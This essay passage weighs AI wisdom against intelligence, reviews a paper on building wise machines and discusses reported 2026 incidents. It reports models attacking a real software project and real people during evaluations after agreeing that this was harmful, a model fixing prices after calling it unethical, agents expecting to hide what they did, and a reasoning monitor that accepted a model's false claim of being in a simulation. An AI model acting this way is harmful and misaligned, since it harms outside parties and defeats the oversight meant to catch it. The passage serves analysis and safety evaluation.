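Recklessness could be either poor judgment or a bad goal, depending on what counts as part of a final goal. Suppose a system gives too little weight to harming strangers compared with finishing a task. If its final goals include those weights, it has bad goals. If they are only a list of things it cares about, its goals are acceptable but it weighs them badly. The definitions of intelligence and wisdom do not settle this, because they describe attaining or choosing a single goal, and most of the difficulty here is in weighing several goals against each other.

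The replays also show why asking a model about its motives is not enough to determine them. Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers to follow-up questions and was more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

Newer models behaved better, but still poorly, in a simulated version of the incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the 30% may overstate how often they would be willing to harm real people.

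### Agreeing that it is harmful and going ahead

Mythos 5 also attacked a real software project during one of AISI's own evaluations in July. AISI (2026) examined why in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published on October 23. The experiment comes close to testing value judgment because it compares the model's statements about an action with its behavior.

AISI gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let the model continue or asked it whether continuing would be harmful. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the model agreed the attack would be harmful but went ahead with it. AISI repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the evaluation, but the rate of attacks did not fall.

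Mythos 5 wrongly justified its actions by treating real targets as simulated, but never made the opposite mistake of treating simulated targets as real. A model that was simply confused should sometimes make both mistakes. Errors that always favor carrying on suggest what AISI calls motivated reasoning, in which the conclusion shapes the argument for it.

Not every model behaves this way in the same situation. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The situation alone therefore doesn't explain the attack. But AISI found similar behavior in other models, including Astra, across a range of related scenarios. AISI tested only cybersecurity exercises, and it cautions that written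 reasoning alone can't establish exactly what drove a model's actions.

A test that collected only the model's answers would have missed the problem, because "yes, this would be harmful" is a good answer. The same gap between answers and actions appeared in a business exercise, where Claude Fable 5 reasoned its way to fixing prices after describing price-fixing as unethical. Good advice may be enough to make Whitcomb's depressed man wise, but the quality of an AI system's advice is poor evidence of what it will do, which someone needs to know before letting it act unsupervised for days.

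A more charitable interpretation of the contradiction is that the question about harm draws attention to harm, whereas a model in the middle of a long exercise may never check for it. On this view, the model has the knowledge to judge correctly but lacks the habit of stopping to check its own reasoning, which some researchers consider the core of wisdom.

### Wisdom as managing one's own reasoning

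*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) defines wisdom as a set of abilities for solving intractable problems, meaning those that analysis and calculation can't solve. A problem may be intractable because two values have no common scale, an outcome would change what a person wants, nobody can list the possible outcomes, the situation is unlike anything the person has experienced, or the calculation would take too long. The paper has eleven authors, including Igor Grossmann, who helped develop the common wisdom model, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

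People handle such problems with what Johnson and colleagues call object-level strategies, such as rules of thumb, stories about what might happen, and formal procedures. These strategies often conflict, as "look before you leap" does with "he who hesitates is lost." A wise person therefore also needs metacognition to get the information a strategy requires, choose between conflicting strategies, and check whether the result makes sense.

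In one of the paper's examples, Daphne, a leading cardiologist, recognizes that she doesn't understand her patient's symptoms. She consults a junior colleague because he knows the patient's history better. After considering whether his expertise applies to this unusual case, she adopts his view.

Throughout this story, Daphne's goal is her patient's recovery. She never chooses a goal, so by the definition of wisdom as goal selection, she shows only intelligence. The same is true of Ron, a political consultant who imagines that his candidate has lost and asks what could have caused it. Only the third example clearly involves a choice of goals. Willa, whose children are quarrelling over money, explains why their relationship should matter more to them in the long run.

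This account of wisdom is broader than goal selection because it also covers knowing one's limits, which the man who tells jokes to widows learned to do when he started asking his sister for advice. It may be too broad. A chess player can't calculate every line, so she uses rules of thumb and decides which of them fits the position. Newell and Simon considered such ways of reducing search central to intelligence, but these methods also fit Johnson and colleagues' description of how people handle intractable problems.

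In another respect the account is narrower, because it does not say which final goals are good. Johnson and colleagues propose giving AI systems the right strategies instead of the "right" values. They ask whose values a system should adopt, given how much people disagree, and why we should assume today's values are correct when values have changed so much even in recent history. A system built around current values might hold back moral progress. *Linkpost to a Summary of "Imagining and building wise machines"* reproduces the abstract of an earlier version, which presents wise AI as an alternative to aligning AI with specific human values. The published paper more cautiously proposes it "in addition to or perhaps instead of" alignment.

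One strategy they suggest is a bias toward inaction, so that a system does nothing if an action risks harm by any of several conflicting human standards. This resembles a rule in Chang's governing layer. Applying it would have kept Claude and Astra out of other people's systems, but someone has to decide which standards count, because nearly every action is harmful by somebody's standard.

The Hugging Face incident is a useful test of the proposal because the agents showed several of the skills it recommends. They noticed what they didn't know and looked for the missing information, considered how their record would look to the scorer, and relied on other agents' expertise. None of these skills made the attack less likely, and most of them helped the agents carry it out.

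Johnson and colleagues could answer that the agents lacked viewpoint balancing, the skill of recognizing and integrating different people's interests. An agent with this skill would have taken account of Hugging Face and its users. That is right, but the answer depends on values. The agents knew that the attack was unethical, so they had recognized that other people had interests. They did not give those interests enough weight, and how much weight to give them is a question about goals.

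The paper acknowledges that metacognition is not all of wisdom, and that most theories include concern for others. It suggests that looking after the common good may often be the best policy even for a selfish agent, for instance one that deals with the same partners repeatedly or has a reputation to protect. These conditions hold for most people most of the time, but they are less likely to hold for an agent that exists for one task and expects to hide what it did.

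### Testing a machine for wisdom

Researchers already test whether AI systems' confidence is calibrated, which is a simple kind of metacognition. If a well-calibrated model assigns 70% confidence to each of 100 answers, about 70 should be right. The test is easy to score because the facts determine which answers are right. Johnson and colleagues consider it too narrow to measure wisdom because the problems that call for wisdom rarely have a correct answer.

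One proposal is to start with the tests that psychologists use on people, in which raters score how someone reasons about a dilemma. For AI systems, the dilemmas would have to be detailed enough to resemble real situations, and they would have to be new because the published ones are in the models' training data. Other models could replace the human raters if their scores agreed with the humans'. Some dilemmas should be ones that an AI agent might itself face, such as whether to carry out a request that is debatably unethical.

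The tests would have to score the reasoning as well as the decision. A system trained only on its decisions might learn to imitate those of a wise person without the reflection behind them, and win a judge's approval for the wrong reasons. As one remedy, the paper suggests asking the system for both its strategy and its answer, and rewarding it only if the combination is correct.

The paper itself describes a difficulty with this. Models often make up explanations of their reasoning that don't match how they reached an answer, so a rater who reads "I may be missing something here" can't tell whether the thought affected the decision. One could find out by changing the situation, as Anthropic did. For example, one could remove the information the model says it is unsure about and see whether the model becomes more careful.

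It is also unclear who should decide what counts as a good answer. Suppose a test asks for advice to three siblings who disagree about selling the family farm, and raters give points for mentioning uncertainty and considering each sibling's view. A model could get full marks by doing both and then recommending something foolish. A neighbor who knows the family and bluntly tells them to sell would get hardly any points, even if the advice was right. The criteria may still be sensible on the whole, but they reflect somebody's opinion about what wisdom is.

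Once such criteria exist, meeting them is a goal that someone else has set, so the test measures whether the system can attain that goal, as other capability tests do. A model that pursues high scores as strongly as Sol did could learn to produce humble-sounding paragraphs without becoming any wiser, and so could people who want to impress their examiners.

AISI's experiment partly avoids this problem because it uses the model's own answer as the standard. AISI didn't need a theory of ethics to see that a model had called an action harmful and then performed it. But the test can detect only inconsistency. A system that openly approved of harming people would pass, and so would one that learned to say that nothing it does is harmful. The test therefore works best on systems that already give decent answers.

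Better test results could mean that a model has improved or that it has learned to avoid detection. METR found it fairly reassuring that Sol's faults were so visible, because this suggests that OpenAI would notice worse ones. If a later model shows far fewer faults, METR could become more worried. METR adds that tests before release can't rule out that a model has learned to avoid detection, because doing so would require deep access to a company's internal systems.

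Johnson and colleagues accept that no test can replace experience in the real world. They conclude that people should give AI systems real responsibilities gradually, so that mistakes are found while they are still small.

### Would a wise machine be a good thing?

Johnson and colleagues take seriously the objection that nobody knows what a wise machine would be like, so nobody knows whether to want one. Human metacognition largely serves to save scarce mental effort, and many human biases may be side effects of that saving. A machine with far more computing power might reflect very differently. But computing costs money, and machines also have to act on incomplete information, so their wisdom might turn out much like ours. Johnson and colleagues also ask whether people could recognize wisdom greater than their own, whether they would reflect less if machines did it for them, and whether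 someone could use a wise machine for malicious ends.

Johnson and colleagues first reply that building wise AI systems would add risk compared with stopping all progress in AI, but they think the attempt is clearly better than making systems ever more capable without any wisdom. This argument is convincing for systems whose goals are roughly right, because humility and checking should prevent many of their mistakes. But the same skills would also help a system with bad goals avoid mistakes, including those that would expose it.

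They also expect people to keep using AI as a tool alongside their own judgment, at least in the medium term. The incidents of 2026 make this less reassuring. In the exercises that went wrong, the Claude models worked for 10 to 34 hours per run with no person involved between actions.

Finally, they argue that the benefits of wisdom reinforce one another. For example, people can step in more easily when something goes wrong if the system explains itself well. This holds only if the explanation is accurate. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning and found that it would have missed Mythos 5's attack, because the monitor too accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation.
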